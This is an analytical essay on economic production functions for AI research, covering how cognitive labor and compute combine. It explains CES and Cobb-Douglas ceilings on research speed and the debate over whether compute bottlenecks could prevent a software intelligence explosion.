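# Production functions for AI research: how cognitive labor and compute combine

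## What a research production function is

In economics, a production function is a formula that gives the output from given amounts of inputs. In the standard example, a factory or a whole economy uses labor and capital (machines, buildings, tools) to produce goods. Economists and AI forecasters now write production functions for AI research too. The inputs are cognitive labor, meaning the thinking and coding that people or AI systems do, and compute, meaning the computation that a company's chips do. The output is progress in AI software, such as better training methods and more efficient code.

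Most of this work goes back to the question of how much faster an AI company would progress if it had a thousand times more research labor but the same chips. AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them, and a company can copy an AI system far more quickly than it can hire people. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies a version of this question. The researchers had to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for 900 times the cognitive labor, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. People can answer such a question from intuition, but to use a formula they must state how they think labor and compute combine.

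### Inputs, output and elasticities

Cognitive labor, L, and experiment compute, E, together yield research effort, R. Experiment compute is the computation used for test runs, which typically train a small model with a new method and compare it with a model trained the old way. For now, R can stand for the pace of software progress relative to today. Chips play the role that machines play in a factory. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) counts computers as capital because they are durable goods that help produce other goods, and notes that, like other capital, they produce nothing without labor.

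The output elasticity of an input is the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more compute brings 0.4% more research, compute has an output elasticity of 0.4. If the elasticity stays at 0.4, doubling compute multiplies research by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the elasticity is the slope of output against the input on logarithmic axes. This slope can vary along the curve.

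Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs rise by the same proportion. If doubling both researchers and chips doubles the research done, returns are constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume constant returns for research effort, but then raise that effort to a power λ, the parallelization exponent, which is at most 1. A λ below 1 accounts for teams that get in each other's way or pursue the same idea. With λ = 0.5, doubling both inputs doubles research effort but raises the rate of discovery by only 41%.

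The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces another. John Hicks introduced it in 1932 and Joan Robinson did so independently in 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, and a lab switches to the cheapest mix of the two that yields the same research as before. If σ = 1, the lab ends up with 10% more compute per researcher. The increase is about 5% if σ = 0.5 and about 21% if σ = 2.

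Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. (Strictly, these are "gross" complements and substitutes, but the AI literature often drops the word.) The dividing line is 1 because of how prices affect each input's share of the budget. At σ = 0.5, the lab can't shift far enough toward compute to offset a rise in wages, so labor takes a larger share of its spending. If labor instead becomes cheap and plentiful, its share shrinks toward zero, almost the whole budget goes to compute, and one more researcher adds very little. Economists call this a bottleneck, and it is why the economists Growiec and Muck treat whether σ is above or below 1 as crucial for long-run growth.

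### The three standard forms

The Leontief function, after the economist Wassily Leontief, is the strictest:

R = min(E, L)

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0, research needs labor and experiment compute in fixed proportion. If we choose units so that today's amounts of both equal 1, the smaller of the two limits the rate of research. A thousand times more labor alone adds nothing, because the new researchers have no chips to test their ideas on.

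Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas proposed a gentler form in 1928:

R = E^a L^(1−a)

The compute weight a lies between 0 and 1. It is the output elasticity of compute, and the output elasticity of labor is 1−a. The exponents add to 1, so returns to scale are constant. Each doubling of labor multiplies output by the same factor regardless of the starting amount, and σ = 1 everywhere. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used a function of this kind for scientists and compute, then introduced a more general form because scientists might be harder to replace with compute than Cobb-Douglas implies.

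That more general form is the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

R = [aE^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the CES production function in a 1961 paper. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (Biddle 2020) uses archival material to trace how that paper was drafted. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution through σ = 1/(1−ρ), so ρ = −1 means σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 means σ = 2. The inputs are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is positive. Some texts, including the HET Website, give ρ the opposite sign and write σ = 1/(1+ρ), so values of ρ from different texts are directly comparable only if the texts use the same convention.

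Cobb-Douglas and Leontief are both limits of this form. As ρ approaches 0, E^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln E and L^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln L, so the bracket is close to 1 + ρ[a ln E + (1−a) ln L]. Taking logarithms and dividing by ρ gives ln R = a ln E + (1−a) ln L, which is Cobb-Douglas in logarithms. The Leontief limit comes from ρ going to minus infinity. If compute is the scarcer input, factoring E out of the bracket gives R = E[a + (1−a)(L/E)^ρ]^(1/ρ). Since L/E exceeds 1, (L/E)^ρ goes to 0, and the remaining factor, a^(1/ρ), tends to 1. So R tends to E, the smaller of the two inputs.

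The table gives the answer to the opening question for each form, with a = 0.5, E held at 1 and L raised from 1 to 1,000. The values of ρ are only illustrative.

| Form | ρ | σ | Output with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | −∞ | 0 | 1 |
| CES, complements | −1 | 0.5 | just under 2 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1 | about 32 |
| CES, substitutes | 0.5 | 2 | about 266 |
| Linear (perfect substitutes) | 1 | ∞ | about 500 |

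In the second row output can never reach 2, whatever the labor input, because complements always imply a ceiling when one input is fixed.

The table also bears on a popular argument that infers the effect of adding researchers from the effect of removing them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were a tenth as numerous or a tenth as fast. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* builds a thought experiment on this idea. It compares companies with the same total compute but different numbers of staff and different amounts of working time, and argues that anyone who expects the understaffed company to achieve much less should expect many fast AI researchers to achieve correspondingly more. Under Cobb-Douglas, this inference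 holds exactly. With a = 0.5, a tenth of the labor cuts output to about a third, and ten times the labor roughly triples it. Under CES with ρ = −1, a tenth of the labor cuts output by 82%, but ten times the labor raises it by only 82%, to less than double. So someone can expect progress to collapse without researchers and still not expect a large speedup from adding more.

### Software efficiency and the uses of compute

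An AI company uses compute for at least three purposes: running experiments (E); running trained AI systems, some of which do research (inference compute, K); and training the models it will release (T). In a two-input function, only experiment compute is a separate input. Inference compute is counted as part of research labor (L), because it runs the AI systems that do some of that labor. Training compute is not an input to the function, but it helps determine how good the resulting model is.

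Papers don't always mean the same thing by "compute." *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the word for inference compute alone, so its conclusions don't carry over to experiments. Tadepalli warns that the model can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training would stop an acceleration.

Research lets developers get more from these chips by raising software efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If a model used to take 1,000 units of training compute and a new method produces an equally good one with 250, A has risen fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a curve of capability against training compute that shifts to the left with each innovation. The company can use less compute to train the same model, or it can use the original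 1,000 units to train a model that would have taken 4,000 with the old method. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so in this example it has quadrupled while physical compute has stayed the same.

Whitfill and Wu apply the same multiplication to AI workers. Suppose an AI that can fully replace a human researcher costs c units of compute to run. The company's research labor is then

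L = H + AK/c

where H is the number of human researchers. With 1,000 people and enough chips for 10,000 AI researchers, labor is 11,000; let software efficiency double and it becomes 21,000. The formula assumes that the advances which make models cheaper to train also make them cheaper to run, and by the same factor. That is convenient, but training and running a model are different jobs.

### Output now and growth over time

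All the forms above are static, meaning they give this year's output from this year's inputs. The thousandfold question as posed is static too, so it leaves out how the speed of research changes afterward. A company could jump to 30 times its old speed when the new researchers arrive, then slow down each year as ideas get harder to find.

Progress in AI research may accelerate because research raises software efficiency, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who raise efficiency further. Suppose AI systems do all the research, the chips are fixed, and the function is Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5. The first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. It doubles the AI workforce, which raises research effort by 41%. If the second and third doublings each need as much work as the first, they take about 8.5 and 6 months. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, they take about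 17 and 24 months. The production function is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine by itself whether progress speeds up or slows down.

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with physical compute and human labor held fixed. Tadepalli defines it formally as a growth rate of AI technology that keeps rising, by a sustained proportion, as the technology improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The faster path in the toy case also meets that standard, because its doubling times of 12 months, 8.5, 6 and so on add up to about 41 months, however many doublings one counts. But acceleration doesn't always lead to infinity in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can outrun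 every exponential and still be finite at every date. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The usual view is that the equations stop fitting at some earlier point. For forecasting, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) instead uses an observable threshold, a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware.

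This approach borrows from economics because growth theorists had already written equations for similar loops, in which technology supports a larger population and a larger population finds more technology. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 used such equations to describe a million years of human history. Much of the mathematics still applies when copies of an AI replace people. Measuring progress as efficiency also avoids the very hard problem of measuring intelligence.

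### What the functions leave out

A model in which only efficiency grows describes more and more workers of the same ability, and Ord remarks that "labour explosion" would be a better name for it. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

Counting labor in a single unit also leads to a conclusion that few people who have worked in research would accept. If L is a sum of efficiency units, enough weak researchers always equal one strong researcher. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

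Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back a software intelligence explosion, and a function of labor and experiment compute has a natural place for only some of them. Diminishing returns go into the dynamic equation, and limits on experiments go into E. The parameters a and ρ capture hard-to-automate tasks crudely at best. The function leaves out training data and the time that some processes take, such as a training run of several months. Ord emphasizes the omission of time. If every trip around the loop takes at least three months, infinitely many trips can't fit into 41 months, so the toy case no longer produces an infinity.

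The right formula is also uncertain. Forethought notes that economists favor CES largely because it is mathematically convenient, and that they often fit it to data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. A thousandfold increase in labor is far outside that range. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the true shape of the function for AI research, since it depends on how much extra intelligence helps and on how AI systems differ from people. They argue that it may be enough to measure the elasticity at the current mix of inputs. That may be enough to judge whether progress is self-reinforcing right now. But at today's mix, every row of the table except Leontief has the same labor elasticity, 0.5, so a lab that measured it perfectly would still not know whether a thousand times the labor would make it twice as fast or 500 times as fast.

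## How much faster research can go when labor is unlimited

When labor and compute are complements, a company with a fixed stock of chips has a top research speed. To derive it from the CES function, choose units so that the company's current experiment compute and current labor both equal 1. Research effort is then 1 as well. Keep compute at 1 and let labor grow:

R = [a + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L rises (at ρ = −1 it is just 1/L). Eventually the labor term is too small to matter, which leaves

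R = a^(1/ρ)

At a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, for example, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times current research effort. More researchers can't raise research effort above this ceiling, and neither can smarter or faster ones if their talent is modeled as extra units of L. Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) has no ceiling. The table shows the ceiling for a = 0.5 and how close a company gets to it with a thousand and a million times the labor.

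| ρ | σ | Effort at 1,000 times the labor | Effort at 1,000,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The last column can mislead when ρ is close to 0. At ρ = −0.4, a company needs about 17 times its current labor to reach half the ceiling. At ρ = −0.2 it needs about 14,000 times, and at ρ = −0.1 about 280 billion times, so the ceiling of 1,024 doesn't matter in practice. In Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson argues that the choice of ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because the speedups are close at ten times the labor (2.8 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 at ρ = 0) but already differ threefold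 at a thousand times.

These figures are for research effort. The ceiling on the pace of progress is the ceiling on effort raised to the parallelization exponent λ. With λ = 0.5, a ceiling of 32 becomes a bit less than 6, and a ceiling of 102 becomes about 10. Davidson treats CES output as the pace itself, which amounts to setting λ = 1. A modeler could also apply the penalty for crowding to labor alone, before combining it with compute. The ceiling then stays the same, since the square root of an unlimited quantity is still unlimited, but the company approaches it more slowly. A thousand times as many researchers would count as only 32 times as many, and at ρ = −0.2 they would raise research effort about fourfold instead of tenfold.

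### The weight on compute

The compute weight, *a*, matters just as much to the ceiling as ρ does, though most of the debate concerns ρ. Raising the compute weight by 1% lowers the ceiling by about 1% at ρ = −1 and by about 5% at ρ = −0.2.

| Compute weight a | Ceiling at ρ = −1 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 20 | about 410 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 54 |
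| 0.5 | 2 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6 |

At a = 0.5, changing ρ from −0.2 to −0.4 cuts the ceiling from 32 to about 6. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.7 while keeping ρ at −0.2 also cuts it to about 6.

Economists usually estimate a from a company's spending. Suppose a company spends $2 on experiment compute for every $1 it spends on researchers. If its last dollar of compute had produced more research than its last dollar of salaries, it would have moved money from salaries to compute until the two produced the same amount. At that point, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more labor, so it must also add twice as much research. With constant returns to scale, the two output elasticities add to 1, so compute's elasticity is two-thirds, the same as its share of the budget. In units where both inputs currently equal 1, that elasticity is a.

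Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI use this method in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending at leading AI companies, and use 0.67 as their central value. The method assumes competitive markets. It goes wrong if a company can't buy all the chips it wants at the going price, or if salaries pay for something besides research. (One commenter on the forum version of Forethought's analysis suggested that companies hire well-known researchers partly to impress investors.)

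Davidson's own choice of a = 0.5 rests on a looser argument. Companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless at the margin. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, uses rough weights of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, which come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The ceiling is sensitive to a, and at ρ = −0.2 the three values imply ceilings of about 7, 32 and 54.

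It also matters that a describes the company's current mix of inputs. In a comment on Forethought's forum post, Greenblatt imagined a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. People in that world could plug ρ = −0.4 into the formula and conclude that AI progress could never be more than a few times faster than it is with Bob alone, however many superintelligences worked on it. That conclusion would be absurd, because existing companies already make progress far faster than Bob would.

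Davidson answered that people in Bob's world would have no reason to use a = 0.5. Bob can't use the chips he already has, so more chips would be worth almost nothing to him. The formula supports this. If a real company has 1,000 researchers and a = 0.5, Bob amounts to a ten-thousandth of its labor, and the output elasticity of compute in his world is only about 0.02. Setting a to that value gives a ceiling more than 10,000 times Bob's speed, which is the same absolute speed as the real company's ceiling. So the formula works well enough in Bob's case, but using it requires knowing how much compute limits research now.

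### An estimate borrowed from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses complementarity to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI had earlier found that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but the essay argues that research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields Epoch AI has examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI grants that this pattern doesn't show how easily labor could substitute for experiments, and it knows of no good estimate for AI research.

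Epoch AI borrows an estimate from elsewhere in the economy. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing is about 0.7. Epoch AI writes that complementarity this strong would make a software-only explosion stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

The essay doesn't show the calculation behind "tenfold," and Davidson says he isn't sure where it comes from. His reconstruction uses the ceiling on research speed. In terms of σ, the ceiling is (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 5 when a = 0.5 and σ = 0.7. (Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets about 6.) This ceiling limits the speed of progress, whereas Epoch AI's tenfold figure limits how far progress gets, and converting one to the other requires a model of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Still, a ceiling of five or six times the current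 speed would rule out a large explosion.

The case looks stronger in the published version of the manufacturing study, Oberfield and Raval (2021), which gives an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7, corresponding to ceilings between 2 and 5. They used census data on more than 180,000 plants a year to compare plants in high-wage and low-wage parts of the United States. Plants use more capital per worker where labor costs more, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within plants. Higher wages also shift sales toward plants that were already capital-intensive. Including this shift raises the elasticity for the whole sector to 0.5 to 0.7.

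Other economists have reached quite different estimates. Oberfield and Raval cite an elasticity of 0.84 for the whole US economy, which would put the ceiling at 38. They also cite an estimate of 1.25 based on differences between countries, and Thomas Piketty's range of 1.3 to 1.6. With an elasticity above 1, there is no ceiling. Davidson was told that estimates of ρ in the literature run from −1.2 to −0.15, which excludes every elasticity above 1. If manufacturing and national economies are the guide, the ceiling could be anywhere from 2 upward, or there could be none, depending on the estimate.

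Epoch AI also makes an argument that doesn't depend on manufacturing. Software libraries and, more recently, language models have already automated much of the programming that research requires, yet scientific progress hasn't accelerated dramatically. Epoch AI acknowledges that this shows how well one research task can replace another, and only indirectly whether thinking can replace experiments. It calls all of this evidence low-quality and doesn't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research, but concludes that an explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

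### The trouble with extrapolating

Two of Davidson's many replies bear directly on the ceiling. The first is that extrapolating is problematic when the ratio of labor to capital in the data varies only about twofold.

With a = 0.5, doubling labor raises research effort by 33% if ρ = −1, by 38% if ρ = −0.4, and by 41% under Cobb-Douglas. An economist whose data cover a single doubling has to tell these cases apart by differences of a few percent, amid everything else that affects output. With a thousand times the labor, the same three functions multiply research effort by about 2, 5 and 32.

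There is also a problem that better data wouldn't fix. Oberfield and Raval define their elasticity as the response of the capital-labor ratio to a small change in relative prices, and they say explicitly that they neither impose nor derive a formula for total production. Their estimate describes the slope of a curve near one point. The assumption that σ stays the same however much labor a company adds comes from the CES function, and it is this assumption that produces the ceiling. (Davidson also expects substitution to be easier in the long run, though Oberfield and Raval already read their figures as long-run responses.)

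This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't favor either side.

 

If CES is unreliable this far out, the true curve could flatten sooner than CES predicts or keep rising for longer. Ho and Whitfill make a similar complaint about standard growth models, which economists built for inputs that grow a few percent a year. The reply removes the manufacturing evidence for a ceiling of 5, but showing that the ceiling is higher would require another argument.

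### Whether a low ceiling is believable

In his second reply, Davidson asks how much faster AI software would improve if trillions of maximally capable AI researchers appeared today, with no new chips. He finds a top speed below 10 times the current pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. At a = 0.5, a top speed of 10 times corresponds to ρ = −0.3 and one of 30 times to about −0.2, so he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

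This is mostly intuition, though Davidson gives reasons for it. He thought through what a company could do with abundant labor and discussed it with AI researchers. Such a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimize every piece of code. A washing machine factory has far less room for such gains, and has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. These are good reasons to think that manufacturing estimates are too low for AI research. But nobody has measured what the gains would add up to, and a list of ways to save compute is compatible with a top speed of either 8 or 80.

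The argument also derives ρ from the ceiling, so that ρ isn't independent evidence about the ceiling. The result depends on a as well. With a = 0.3, the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 gives a ceiling of about 17, so Epoch AI's number is compatible with Davidson's minimum of 10. With a = 0.67, even a ceiling of 10 requires ρ above about −0.17.

The speedups that companies have seen so far are too small to show which production function is right. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a Cobb-Douglas model of the researcher's work implies that each researcher became about 2.8 times as productive. With Greenblatt's weights, that makes research as a whole 1.77 times as fast. Under CES with the same weights, the figure would be about 1.7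 at ρ = −0.4 and 1.55 at ρ = −1. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty about how much the extra code is worth.

Greenblatt made a historical argument that relies less on intuition. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, while the labor in frontier AI research has grown by three or four. If ρ = −0.4, the two inputs matter equally now, and labor has grown by three orders of magnitude, then compute was such a severe bottleneck in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 1%. Greenblatt doubts that the effect was so small. Davidson found the argument compelling and moved further toward values of ρ above −0.2. The argument is much weaker, however, if the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the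 largest models, which has grown far less than raw compute.

Davidson concedes that a skeptic can still accept a low ceiling on the speedup. The main difficulty is that less able staff would then slow research a lot, while more able staff would speed it up only a little. Greenblatt illustrates this with his own version of the slow-company thought experiment. He guesses that OpenAI would be perhaps ten times slower with a staff of slower, less able aliens, and says it would be surprising if the returns to better staff stopped at exactly the level of its present researchers.

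CES allows for such an asymmetry. At ρ = −0.4 and a = 0.5, dividing labor by 32 makes research about ten times slower, while multiplying labor by 32 makes it only about three times faster. The skeptic can also argue that being near the bend of the curve, where cutting labor slows research a lot and adding labor speeds it up only moderately, is no coincidence. Companies choose how much to spend on each input, and one that spends heavily on both will tend to be near that bend.

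Evidence from other sciences gives the skeptic some support. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), derives a similar "speed limit" for research in general. He cites a 2019 study he coauthored, which estimated the substitution parameter separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in every field and about −1 in the median field. With a = 0.5, that would mean a ceiling of 2. But the study relied on variation in the people doing the research, so it doesn't directly measure whether thinking can replace computation. AI research also involves a good deal of both cognition and experiments. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up progress enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of cognition, such as pure math or software design, but only modestly in fields that depend on experiments.

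Jones's limit is somewhat looser than a^(1/ρ) because he lets a lab reallocate its budget. In his example, machines take a third of research spending, people take the rest, and ρ is −1. If the machines become infinitely productive, progress speeds up 1.5-fold with the same number of people. But the lab no longer needs to spend anything on machines, so it can hire 50% more people, which raises the speedup to 2.25-fold. An AI company with free labor could likewise spend its whole salary budget on chips. At a = 0.5, this would double its compute and every finite ceiling in the first table, though its hardware would no longer be fixed.

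A skeptic can also argue for a low ceiling without any claim about compute. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. He proposes that usable research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools can divide up and coordinate. This limits progress at any given moment even under Cobb-Douglas, although better tools can raise the limit.

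Davidson had considered a similar idea in his exchange with Greenblatt, using a function that rises almost in a straight line and then flattens. He rejected it, partly because it would have to start flattening just above the current pace to give a low ceiling, and partly because no other science has grown so large that adding researchers became pointless.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), automating coding further matters less and less as experiment compute runs short. The project says that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

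Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, a software intelligence explosion raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. At the three- to fourfold yearly software progress that Epoch AI reports, that rise would take about eight to ten years, so a company would have to average eight to ten times the current pace to achieve it in one. If the ceiling on the speedup is 5 or 6 times, this is impossible even at top speed from the first day, unless better software also stretches the compute available for experiments. A ceiling of 10 times barely allows it, and only if ideas don't get harder to find.

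## What counts as the compute input

Whether better software raises the ceiling on research effort depends on how the modeler defines compute, even with the same parameters. Suppose an AI company has a fixed stock of chips and more research labor than it can use. With ρ = −0.4 and a = 0.5, its research effort can reach at most 5.7 times today's level. Its researchers then make AI software ten times as efficient. If the compute input is chip-hours spent on experiments, the ceiling stays at 5.7. If the input is the number of experiments, and each one now needs a tenth of the chip-hours, the company can run ten times as many and the ceiling rises to 57. If only experiments close to the size of the company's best model count, the ceiling stays at 5.7, because that model has also grown tenfold in effective compute.

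### Experiments, AI researchers and training runs

Most of the debate about bottlenecks concerns experiments, but the models differ.

| Work | What compute does | Where it enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Runs experiments | Beside labor, in research effort |
| Whitfill and Wu, first version | Runs experiments | Beside labor, in chip-hours |
| Whitfill and Wu, second version | Runs experiments | Beside labor, as a number of near-frontier experiments |
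| Tadepalli | Runs AI researchers | Inside labor |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All three jobs | Experiments and AI researchers feed research; training feeds capabilities |
| Epoch AI, on software progress | Trains large models | Limits which innovations pay off |

A shortage of inference compute limits how many AI researchers can run, and better software eases it directly by reducing the compute each one needs. A shortage of training compute limits the capabilities of the finished AI system but not the number of experiments, so in Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithms could keep improving while capabilities lag. Someone who says that compute will stop an acceleration could mean any of these shortages, and we can learn little about the others from evidence about one.

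AI researchers also need chips that could otherwise run experiments, but the ceilings for unlimited labor assume that labor uses no chips. If AI systems do all the research and the function is Cobb-Douglas, a company gets the most research by giving a fraction a of its research chips to experiments and the rest to the AI researchers. At a = 0.5, each gets half, so a company that had been using nearly all of those chips for experiments would have to cut experiments by about half. A model with fixed E leaves out this cut.

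### How companies divide their compute

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. According to Epoch AI, which worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also booked $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumed two years and so put that year's research compute at $2 billion. Nobody outside the company knows where it draws the line between research and training, so Epoch AI added the two into $5 billion of research and development compute. (The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.)

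Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs of released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The final runs totaled about $500 million, or a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Much of that 90% is probably experiment compute in the strict sense, but not all of it.

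In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. MiniMax's higher share would suggest that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video model, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% without it.

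These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, either between runs or while someone looks for a bug, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

The 2024 breakdown has no separate line for compute used by AI systems that do research, and this use has since grown quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement from July, reports that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, but it must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect the compute left for experiments, while a rise from 0.3% to 30% would reduce it substantially. Internal use of agents, counted in tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), grew about 22-fold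 over the same months. OpenAI cautions that neither number measures research progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits a trend to such figures. Use that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. OpenAI's total compute budget is growing far more slowly. Epoch AI puts the company's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Unless agents become much cheaper to run, their use will have to grow more slowly or take chips from other work.

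Outsiders can't easily tell how much research compute goes to running agents rather than experiments. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on the share of research spending that goes to inference and found none. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, so agents had evidently not crowded out experiments there. But OpenAI's stock of compute had also grown a great deal, and the company expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

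### Counting experiments instead of chips

A fixed amount of experiment compute buys less and less if experiments have to keep pace with the models they are meant to improve. A test that was informative for a model the size of GPT-2 may tell researchers little about one that takes thousands of times more compute to train. To allow for this, Whitfill and Wu replace experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

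N = xE/T

E/T is the number of full-size training runs that the experiment compute is enough for, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If E equals T, the company has enough compute for one full-size experiment. If a run a thousandth of that size is just as informative, x and N are both 1,000.

Software efficiency cancels out of this ratio. A better algorithm multiplies the effective compute of both the experiments and the model they are meant to inform by A, and AE/AT equals E/T. With chips fixed, N therefore stays fixed however good the software gets, unless x rises. If N and labor are complements, a fixed N puts a limit on research that better software can't raise.

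The company could avoid this problem, at least for a while, by keeping the effective size of its best model fixed and using each gain in efficiency to train an equally capable model with less compute. T would then shrink as A rises, and N would grow in step with A. The company would give up some capability now in exchange for faster research.

### What four companies' choices imply

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, and they did it for both versions of the input. Their method relies on the same assumption as the estimates of a from company budgets, that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want. For a CES function, with w the wage and p the price of a unit of compute, this gives

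ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + σ ln(a/(1−a))

The second term is a constant, so a plot of the log of compute per researcher against the log of the relative price of labor has slope σ.

For the frontier version, the price that matters is the price of one near-frontier experiment, pT/x. Substituting it into the same equation adds a term:

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all to 2024. The regression tables list 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but these date ranges add up to 25. The quality of the data varies a lot. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include sales and operations staff as well as researchers. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind through 2023 and for OpenAI's years as a nonprofit, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites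 and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. Training compute is the sum over the company's models in Epoch AI's database, or the previous year's figure in a year without a major release.

Nobody publishes a time series for experiment compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu set experiment compute (E) to a third of training compute (T) for every company in every year.

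The estimate of σ is 2.58 with raw compute, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes, and −0.10 with near-frontier experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case. The table gives these results and the main checks, with standard errors in brackets.

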